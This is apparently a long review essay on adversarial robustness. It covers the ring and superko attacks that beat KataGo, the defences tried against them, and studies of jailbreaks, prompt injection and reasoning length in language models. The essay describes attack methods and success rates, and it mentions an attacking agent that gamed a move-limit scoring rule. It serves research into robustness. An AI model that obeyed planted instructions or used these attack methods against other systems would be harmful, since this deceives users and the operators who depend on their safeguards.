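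They tested KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. When KataGo used 25 visits, they found at least one position in every game where the extra stones made it choose a losing move. With 50 visits, they found one in 68% of the games. After a short look, amateur players confirmed that 90% of a sample of the added stones were meaningless. The amateurs also recognised all the sampled mistakes that programs made without search, but only 70% of those made with it, because search tends to prevent the most obvious errors.

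Lan and colleagues noted that the passing adversary would lose under realistic scoring, which is a fair criticism of the passing attack but does not apply to the cyclic one. Wang and colleagues objected that an opponent cannot make KataGo put a useless stone on the board. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, so the altered history implies that KataGo has just chosen a strange move. Lan and colleagues found that the network relied too heavily on the last move, and that averaging its output over two different move orders made it harder to mislead. Their positions show that KataGo makes simple mistakes, but an attacker also needs a way to reach such positions. The cyclic adversary found one, while Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not.

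Later work has extended these attacks to other games, sometimes under different conditions. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies programs that learn by self-play in small poker and grid games, where an attacker can remove some of the victim's legal moves before each decision. In the largest poker game, a program that normally lost 0.09 units a hand lost 0.63 when moves were removed at random and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose them. Self-play clearly does not prepare a program for this. But even a perfect player would do worse without its best moves, so the result cannot show how well these programs withstand an opponent who follows the rules.

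### Whether the programs are still superhuman

Some people concluded from the cyclic attack that no Go program had been superhuman. The case for this is stronger than it first appears, because Pelrine made legal moves and had no help during the games. Professionals also prepare for important opponents by studying their games, often with a computer, and nobody discounts their wins for it. A player who loses 14 games out of 15 to a well-prepared amateur would not normally count as the best in the world.

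The opposing view is that average strength and exploitability are different, and that people who called Go programs superhuman only ever meant their average strength. KataGo is as strong as ever against opponents who do not know the attack, and the world's best player still needs handicap stones to beat it.

KataGo's weakness came to light after an adversary had played about a million training games against versions of it that could not learn from their defeats. No one can run the same test on a professional, so nobody knows how exploitable the best human players are, and the comparison with people is incomplete. A professional who lost a ring of stones would presumably watch for the same attack in later games, and that ability to adapt is part of what makes a player hard to exploit. KataGo does not adapt between training runs, so it keeps repeating the mistake.

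KataGo is therefore superhuman in ordinary play, judging by its results against a wide range of opponents. It is not superhuman in its worst case, because it loses large groups in positions that a beginner could save. This conclusion does not depend on any assumption about how exploitable people are.

A program's worst-case performance matters more when someone is likely to find and exploit its weaknesses. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in the roughly three years that enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo. Finding the cyclic attack took thousands of processor-days, but Pelrine then used it without computer assistance.

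## Experiments that tried to make KataGo robust

Tseng and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original cyclic attack, later tested three ways of defending KataGo against it, and new attackers beat all three. The first was Wu's defence, begun in December 2022, which trained KataGo on examples of the attack. The team's own two defences were repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. The weakness had looked easy to repair, because a Go player can easily teach a novice to avoid the attack and a superhuman program should be able to learn the same lesson.

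### Three definitions of robustness

Human robustness compares a program with a person of ordinary skill. In the definition, an observer who knows exactly when KataGo is about to blunder has an amateur play those moves instead, without telling the amateur what will happen next. If the amateur would consistently and intentionally turn the loss into a win, KataGo is not human-robust. The definition needs the observer because an amateur who chose when to step in would have to foresee KataGo's mistakes. It requires intention because some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can spoil an attack by accident. They lose this habit as they improve.

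Training-compute robustness measures how much compute it takes to train an opponent that beats a program. For a program π with a fixed amount of calculation per move, *R*(*p*) is the least compute that can train an opponent to beat π in at least a fraction 1 − *p* of games, using no more calculation per move than π does. Nobody can try every way of training an opponent, so experiments give only an upper limit. If an attacker that took 3,671 processor-days to train wins 75% of its games, *R*(0.25) is at most 3,671 processor-days. Repeating π's own training would produce an equal opponent, which would win half the games, so *R*(0.5) is at most the compute used to train π. Tseng and colleagues report the compute used to train each attacker as a percentage of that amount.

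Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results improve when it searches more before each move. As a baseline, the researchers measured how quickly each program improved against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If a program needs more visits to beat an attacker than to beat the copy, extra search is a poor defence against that attacker.

A program can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, it might overcome an attack with a little more search, and so do well by the last standard, but still make mistakes at ordinary settings that no amateur would make.

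The attackers learned in much the same way as the original adversary. Some started from the finished cyclic adversary. Others started from an early version that had not yet learned to make rings, which gave them a better chance of finding a different attack.

### Training on hand-made positions

As Go players found other arrangements that KataGo misjudged, Wu gradually raised the share of self-play games that started from hand-made ring positions to a few tenths of a percent. The adversary that inspired this defence had won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and it now won none.

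Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary, which then won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained it for several more months against successive KataGo networks. It then beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspected that training on Wu's positions had taught KataGo to resist many versions of the attack, so the adversary had to specialise in one that still worked.

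In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May, the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary further, against the May 2024 network, for 293 processor-days. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 1,024. The researchers stopped training because games against deeper searches were using more and more computation. The adversary's win rate was still rising, so it could probably have exceeded 56%.

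KataGo used about 8,000 processor-days of training between the December and May networks, 27 times as much as the new attack used, but almost all of this was ordinary self-play. If 0.3% of it went into games that started from hand-made positions, those games used about 24 processor-days, or a twelfth of what the attack used. Patching a known attack therefore takes little compute, but finding the next one also takes fairly little for someone who can start from an old attack. Including the training it inherited, the May 2024 attacker took 3,671 processor-days, compared with 2,223 for the original.

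### The gift attack

An attacker that started from the early, ring-free version of the adversary found a different fault in the December 2023 network. The fault involves superko, a rule forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position.

The attacker arranges the stones so that KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. The exchange brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life, and KataGo loses the game. In an example on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the first hundred or so moves look normal and KataGo takes an early lead.

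The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would not help KataGo even without superko. KataGo probably makes the mistake because superko almost never changes which move is best, so training taught the network little about the rare shapes in which it does.

The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, eight times the superhuman threshold. Training the attack took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. The attack worked much less well against deeper search, probably because the trap is only a few moves long and a search can find it. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

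Wu found that older networks also misjudged positions from the gift attack, so the fault was probably not a side effect of the training against rings. It had gone unnoticed while people studied KataGo's other weaknesses, which suggests that more such faults may remain.

Finding it also took some supervision. During training, the attacker learned to prolong many games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. At one point 59% of its games ended this way. The researchers stopped this by counting such games as worse than the heaviest ordinary defeat.

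### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated both attack and defence, so that neither needed hand-made positions. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. The defender trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
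2. A new attacker, which started as a copy of the previous one, trained against a frozen copy of the improved defender.

When it used 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against. It also still resisted earlier attackers, probably because its training data included games from all the previous rounds. But defenders rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the attackers played very badly by ordinary standards. Defenders also remained vulnerable when they used only a few visits.

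The last attacker beat the last defender in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every attacker in the series used rings, some with a tiny group inside and others with a very large one. In the middle rounds, the attacker surrounded territory of its own and let the defender invade it, which produced a ring from the opposite direction. People would defend against all these attacks in much the same way, but each was largely a new problem for the network.

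The last attacker built on training from eight earlier rounds, an advantage that an outsider would not have. The researchers therefore trained another attacker from the early version that did not make rings, without access to the intermediate defenders. It also learned to make rings, and won 81% of games against the last defender at 512 visits. Its training used less than 5% of the compute used to train that defender. In a typical game, the attacker threatens to split the ring at one point. The defender protects that point and so fills its own last liberty, when it could have saved the ring by capturing one of many loose stones.

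This attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Another independent attacker, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended network, so the nine rounds protected the program considerably against independent attackers when it searched deeply.

Progress in training an attacker is hard to predict, so it is uncertain how long that protection would last. The original adversary improved little for several hundred processor-days before it found a strategy that worked against deep search. An attacker that has stopped improving may have reached its limit or be about to make a similar jump.

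The defender also became weaker at ordinary Go. The June 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Robustness and strength need not conflict in Go, since a perfect player would have both. The defender may have become weaker because it played so many games against a strange opponent, or because the researchers had switched off several features of KataGo's self-play for simplicity.

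Training the nine attackers took 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the nine defenders. To save compute, the researchers stopped training some attackers early. In three of the middle rounds, the attacker never trained against an opponent using more than 32 visits, so the next defender had a weak attacker to learn from. The experiment is therefore a better test of what repeated adversarial training can achieve with modest compute than of what it could achieve in principle.

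### Replacing the convolutional network

The cyclic attack also works against several other Go programs, all of which probably use convolutional networks. This and Wu's explanation, that a network built from local steps learns to count a ring's liberties more than once, suggested that convolution might be the cause. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer.

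Their transformer divided the board into 100 patches, each two points by two. In every layer, a calculation called attention determines how much information each patch takes from each of the others. The researchers kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and general training method, but generated all the self-play games with transformers so that the program could not copy ways of playing from a convolutional network.

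The program trained for 563 processor-days, a tiny fraction of what KataGo had used. The researchers estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to rings. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 processor-days of training, an attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

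The same attacker beat a small convolutional program that the team had trained in a similar way for comparison, so the weakness it exploited was not peculiar to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable to rings early in training. The original adversary beat them more often as they grew stronger at ordinary Go, perhaps partly because it had learned to exploit habits of strong programs that a poorly trained one does not yet have. Even so, this result counts against the hope that ordinary improvement will gradually remove the weakness.

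The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower strength than the transformer, so transformers may be slightly more robust. Tseng and colleagues also cite ResTNet, a network that mixes convolution and transformer layers. It evaluated a fixed set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but still made mistakes, and a fixed set is an easier test than an attacker that can adapt.

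The weakness can therefore occur without convolution, but Wu's account of double counting could still be partly right. A transformer trained on the same kinds of games could learn a similar shortcut, because it works nearly as well there. The researchers regard self-play as a likely cause, since a program that plays only opponents like itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They could not rule out a more general limitation of neural networks, or that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

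### How much protection the defences gave

Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues had, so they put the original attack's compute at 10% of KataGo's instead of 14%.

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as % of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | original rings | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
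| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | new rings | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | new rings | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Defender after nine rounds | last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
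| Defender after nine rounds | separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained rings | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high mainly because the transformer received so little training. That percentage includes the 2,223 processor-days already used to train the original adversary.

The defences stopped every fixed attack almost completely, and most of the new attackers did worse against deep search than the original had. The defensive training in the nine rounds used only about 1% as much compute as KataGo's own training, so a larger effort might do much better. Tseng and colleagues thought training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

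But none of the programs met the weakest version of the human standard. An amateur who took over at the right moment could defeat the new cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captured the ring.

An expert on the team also carried out several of the attacks by hand. The defended programs were trained on many examples of rings but still did not learn the general idea, which people pick up from a few examples.

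### Why the training did not generalise

In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly. But he called the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such positions.

Rings are difficult partly because they break several useful rules at once. Go players use the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. A group with two false eyes is normally dead, but it can be alive if it forms a loop through both eyes. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. People find this confusing at first too, but usually understand it once someone explains it.

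The number of combinations is also enormous, because the result of a race to capture depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, the sizes of their eyes, possible ko fights and how many groups are involved. Wu expects that some unusual combination with a large enough ring will still defeat the network even after much more training.

In the nine rounds, each attack took an average of 568 processor-days to find. At that rate, finding a hundred attacks would take about 57,000 processor-days, more than all of KataGo's training up to May 2024, and nobody knows whether a hundred would be enough.

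Training on a narrow set of positions works much better when the goal is equally narrow. An ordinary Go program is almost useless on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a famous Japanese collection from the early 1700s, because the problem involves a very rare kind of capturing race. Wu told Go Magic that he trained a copy of KataGo on this one position for a week, and about halfway through it began to find moves missing from the human analyses he had seen. Volunteers continued the work for months. Such a program only has to handle positions that can arise from one starting point, not everything an opponent can create, as a robust Go program must.

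### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them. One idea is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes the numbers inside the network until it fails, rather than searching for a complete game that makes it fail. The network is then trained to withstand those changes. This avoids playing millions of games, but some of the changes may not correspond to any position that can occur in Go.

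*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, another way to find weaknesses. It searches for varied situations in which a program does badly, without training an attacker. Finding many faults quickly would reduce the work that used the most resources in the nine rounds. In Go, someone would still need to check whether an opponent could bring about the situations MADRID found.

A different approach is to make the defender learn more from each example. This would address the problem most directly, because KataGo has already trained on many kinds of rings. However, Tseng and colleagues have no specific method for this, and note that existing training methods for Go programs do not generalise in this way.

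**Populations of opponents** could replace ordinary self-play. In one method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the system keeps every strategy it has trained. In each round it calculates the best mixture of those strategies, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture and adds it to the collection. If it starts with only rock in rock-paper-scissors, it adds paper and then scissors. The best mixture is then one third of each, which no strategy can beat.

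PSRO might discover rings without human help and train the program to handle them. But in Go, each round's new strategy would have to be good at finding faults, which can take a lot of compute, as the nine rounds showed. Tseng and colleagues call population methods promising and cite DeepMind's StarCraft program and work by Czempin and Gleave on reducing exploitability.

**Equilibrium-seeking methods** are meant to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, penalises moving too far from a reference strategy, which helps learning settle. It then uses the settled strategy as the next reference and repeats the process. Stratego has hidden pieces and a game tree 10^175 times larger than Go's, so the method can work on very large games. But DeepNash, like KataGo, relies on a neural network trained on only a small part of the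 game, so it could misjudge rare positions for the same reason.

**Updating during use** would let a program learn from its defeats, as a professional presumably would. The fall in one attacker's win rate from 65% to 3% shows that KataGo can learn to stop a particular attack. The program would still lose some games first, and an attacker with a private copy could prepare several attacks in advance. This remedy therefore suits a program that plays many low-stakes games better than one that must avoid even one serious failure.

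No published study appears to have tested population methods, DeepNash or updating during use as a defence for a superhuman Go program. Their success in other games is a reason to try them, but it does not show that they would remove KataGo's blind spots.

### KataGo in late 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers, mainly to gain strength and efficiency. Version 1.16.5 added experimental support for training them, but the first official version that could play with them was 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026. According to KataGo's training site, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and the site now lists a transformer as the run's strongest network. The developers think training problems still limit these networks.

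Work on known faults continued at least through 2025. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that one privately trained network, released in April 2025, might lack later corrections to blind spots in the official networks. It also says that a small network tuned to win games against superhuman opponents may play badly when behind or in unfamiliar positions. The 2026 updates do not give the current share of training games that start from hand-made positions.

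No published attack on the new transformer networks has turned up, so their robustness is unknown. The earlier vision transformer's defeats are a reason to expect that the new networks also have trouble with rings. But the earlier program was much weaker and was not trained on hand-made cyclic positions, so its 78% loss rate is a poor estimate for the new networks.

Tseng and colleagues also left out the larger convolutional networks that KataGo introduced in May 2024, because running them would have required changes to their software. Their last attack on KataGo took 293 processor-days of additional training, or about five weeks on eight V100 graphics processors. A similar test of the 2026 networks might take longer, but a university laboratory should be able to run it.

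## Whether general models are more robust

KataGo learned one game, mostly by playing against itself. A language model learns from a huge range of human writing, and this breadth may help it recognise unusual cases and reason through them when its learned patterns fail. But like KataGo, it is a neural network trained mostly to get good average results, so it may have similar weaknesses, which only methods aimed at robustness itself would remove.

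Much of the evidence concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model break its safety rules. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of cases where the attack works as intended.

### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The team included Tseng and Gleave, who had worked on the Go attacks. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because these have clear wrong answers. The researchers counted only examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a lack of robustness.

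Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, an attack that almost always fooled the smallest model fooled one with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a task of identifying the longer of two words, size gave no protection against attack, although accuracy on ordinary inputs rose from 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

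Size also protects better against some attacks than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute different jailbreaks needed, much as Tseng and colleagues did for attacks on Go programs. The attack that needed the most compute succeeded within ten tries 99% of the time against a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 73% of the time against one with 7 billion. For the attack that needed the least compute, the success rate fell only from 99% to 94%, and a real attacker would presumably choose that attack.

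Safety training also had uneven effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one model of 8 billion parameters after each stage of its training. All three attacks always succeeded before the model had learned to follow instructions. They succeeded 31% to 50% of the time after it had learned from examples of good answers, but 54% to 90% of the time after two further stages. In another model, extra safety training reduced one attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised another's from 36% to 67%.

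### Training on attacks

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. Five rounds cut the attacks' success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute.

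The researchers also ran a harder test, using attacks that the training had not included. When they changed the original attack slightly, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they changed it more, no model reliably withstood it. The large models had therefore learned something broader than the training examples, which supports the case for scale, but their protection was limited, as KataGo's was when attackers found new kinds of rings.

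Howe and colleagues then asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both use more compute. For every size of model they studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. As an invented example, if the attacker's compute had to grow as the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 100 times more would force the attacker to use only 10 times more. But as models grew, attacks needed more compute relative to defence, so defenders of much larger models might eventually have the advantage. That forecast extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

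Results against fixed attacks can be misleading for general models, as they were for KataGo's defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who adapted their attacks to 12 recently published defences. Almost no failures had been reported in the original tests, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Longer thinking

Many current language models reason in writing before they answer, and their developers can vary how long they reason. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps models resist attacks. It used two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them on the attacks.

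In one set of tests, an attacker controlled part of a mathematics problem, which the model had instructions to ignore, and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The attacker succeeded more often with more effort, but for any fixed amount of effort the success rate tended towards zero as the model thought for longer. Longer thinking also stopped most prompt injections in web pages. These results are the best evidence that general ability can produce robustness, because longer thinking both improved the models' ordinary answers and made them harder to mislead.

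Thinking longer helped much less when the rules were vague. An automated attacker that could reword requests for harmful information succeeded within a few tries at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues blamed this on a mismatch between their scoring and the models' rules, since a reworded request may be one that the model is allowed to answer. In a separate test, 40 people who didn't know how long o1-preview was thinking tried to make it break its rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and still only 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between differed little.

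Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar results in 12 open models. When they raised the limit on one model's reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Another model refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

The benefit reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. By that standard, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has a chance *p* of containing something harmful, the chance that *L* tokens contain something harmful is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* = 0.0001, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Harmful content in the reasoning matters when an attacker can read it, or when the model can send messages or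 run programs while it reasons. KataGo's search has no such risk, because nothing happens on the board until it chooses a move.

Whether extra thinking makes a model more robust may depend on its earlier training. An o1 model that could process images misclassified 46% of a set of pictures altered to mislead such systems, and still misclassified 39% at the highest level of thinking shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that extra thinking helps only if the model can still make sense of the altered input. They told three image-reading models to disregard misleading content. This made the model with the most adversarial training much harder to attack, but did not help the model with none. If they are right, reasoning adds to the robustness a model gets from training but cannot replace it.

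### Easy questions asked repeatedly

Some failures occur without an attacker. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four variants correctly in each of four separate tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

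The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families under the stricter rule. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families.

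If Astra's mistakes were spread evenly and at random, it would pass only 0.978^16, or about 70%, of the families. It passed far more, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families, which makes them more like KataGo's blind spots than random slips. But Astra sometimes answered correctly in those families, whereas KataGo still misplayed some ring positions after a billion visits.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. That fits McDonald and colleagues' explanation, since reasoning cannot recover a detail the model failed to detect. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

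The exam does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in May and June 2026 and kept a starting question only if at least one of five models then available got it wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. He gives no figure for people answering 16 times.

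Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared about 20 models on several versions of the same questions. On school mathematics problems, the median accuracy was 93.8%, but the median share of problems that a model solved in every wording was 77.8%. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the figures were 70.6% and 46.1%. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the gap on the exam.

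### The same chess position, rotated

Rotating the board 180 degrees doesn't change the value of a chess position with no pawns and no castling. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this symmetry to test whether six language models judged positions or merely reacted to familiar text. Each model scored 500 pairs of positions written in standard chess notation. The researchers counted a pair as consistent if the two scores differed by no more than three pawns, roughly the value of a knight.

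Even the most consistent model did this in only 10.6% of the rotated pairs. The models often seemed unable to read the position. Together they declined to score 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation, and in 818 of those refusals they wrongly stated that one side had more than one king. Rotation puts White's pieces where Black's usually stand, so the text differs from nearly all the chess notation likely to be in a model's training data.

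Less unusual changes caused fewer problems. GPT-5.1 was consistent in about 3% of pairs when the board was rotated, 73% when it was mirrored left to right, and 97% when the researchers described the same position in plain English. Its judgement therefore depended heavily on how familiar the written form was.

The models date from late 2025, and five of the six answered without reasoning first, so these rates should not be applied to current models. The rotated positions were also artificial, since Hu and colleagues made them by removing pawns from randomly played games. Specialised chess programs also make such errors. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which Stockfish and Leela both failed similar checks, and another in which Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched more deeply. A comparable test of a language model would run the same model with and without reasoning.

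### How these failures compare with KataGo's

The rules of Go determine whether KataGo has lost. A wrong sum or a wrong count of mugs is equally clear, but people often disagree about whether an answer to a dubious request is harmful. Some of the failures in jailbreak studies therefore reflect unclear rules or a faulty judge, and more reasoning by the model would not remove them.

The space of inputs is also much larger for language. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more possible 39-token messages than there are states in Go. Most of these messages are nonsense, but an attacker can still send them, whereas KataGo's opponents must reach a dangerous position through legal moves. Training on known attacks can cover only a tiny part of either space, so how well a system generalises from those attacks matters more than how many it has seen.

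A general model may have an advantage here because people can tell it a rule in words, such as to ignore instructions in a certain document, and it can apply that rule to a document it has never seen. Nobody can tell KataGo to watch out for rings, and its search relies on the same network that misjudges them. The gains from longer thinking on tasks with clear rules support this argument, as does the large models' resistance to slightly altered attacks.

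The chess results, the adapted attacks on 12 defences and the success of low-effort jailbreaks against larger models support the opposite view, that robustness needs its own methods. The language-model studies may also underestimate what a determined attacker could do. OpenAI's automated attacker had at most 25 attempts at each task, while the program that learned to beat KataGo played about a million training games. The original ring attack also used far more compute, relative to the compute used to train its target, than any attack in these studies.

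## General models and specialised systems tested on the same tasks

A specialised system is worth building only if it does its task better or more cheaply than a general model could. A fair test would match the two on training compute, data and running costs, but very few tests do. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest, because it compares three closely related models on programming contests.

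### Hand-written strategies in programming contests

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a general language model, to reason before answering. It made a second version, o1-ioi, by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a contest strategy written by its researchers. The version is named after the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students. OpenAI compared both models with o1's successor, o3, which had more reinforcement learning but no hand-written contest strategy.

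IOI contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. A problem has several subtasks, such as versions with smaller inputs, which earn part of the points. Contestants may submit 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on every subtask. The strategy for o1-ioi chose its 50 programs like this:

1. It treated each subtask as a separate problem, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
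2. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and check that they were valid.
3. The strategy grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all the test inputs.
4. It ranked the groups by a learned estimate of quality and by the errors their programs made. A group lost points each time the strategy submitted one of its programs. OpenAI tuned the size of these penalties on problems from earlier years.
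5. It submitted the best program from the top group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest.

OpenAI also tested the models on past contests from Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 1807 | 156 (programs chosen at random) |
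| o1-ioi with the strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

The strategy gained o1-ioi 57 points at the IOI, where a gold medal needed about 360, but o3 scored far higher without it. o3's submissions for each problem were simply the 50 programs, out of only about 1,000, on which it had used the most computation. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking answers. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared that program's outputs with those of its faster solution.

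Both systems had the same problems and submission limit, but OpenAI had trained o3 with much more compute and on newer data. It did not report a test of o3 with the hand-written strategy. The results therefore show that a new general model outperformed a specialised version of the previous one, but they do not show whether the strategy would have helped o3.

Later systems suggest that such strategies are still useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar grouping and ranking procedure to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the IOI 2025 problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA combined such a strategy with specialised training. They trained a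 model with 550 billion parameters on another model's solutions to contest problems. In each of five rounds, their system wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to write the next batch.

On the IOI 2025 problems, the specialised training raised the model's average score on a single try from 273 to 304 out of 600, and the five rounds raised it to 502. A further adapted version attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, before they were public, and scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human. The system followed the contestants' rules on time, submissions and internet access, but it used up to 760 graphics processors. The last adaptations may have added little to the score, since five runs of the standard procedure averaged 521.7 and the best reached 545.8.

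A general model nevertheless did better on single tries. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% of the points on the IOI 2025 problems, compared with 50.7% for NVIDIA's specialised model. A version of the NVIDIA model trained on GLM-5.2's solutions scored 59.4%. Ficek and colleagues did not test GLM-5.2 with the five rounds of submissions, so the comparison doesn't show which model would score higher if both had five rounds. The comparison also did not control for model size or training compute.

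The benefit of specialised training was clearest in a small model. NVIDIA's model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time, scored 21.7% of the IOI points before this training and 48.5% after it. The higher score beat that of the 550-billion-parameter model without specialised training, although the small model was slightly behind the larger one on two other sets of contest problems.

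### Mathematics

In July 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which suggested extra points and lines to draw, with an engine that deduced what followed from the resulting diagram. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

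A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI language model each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

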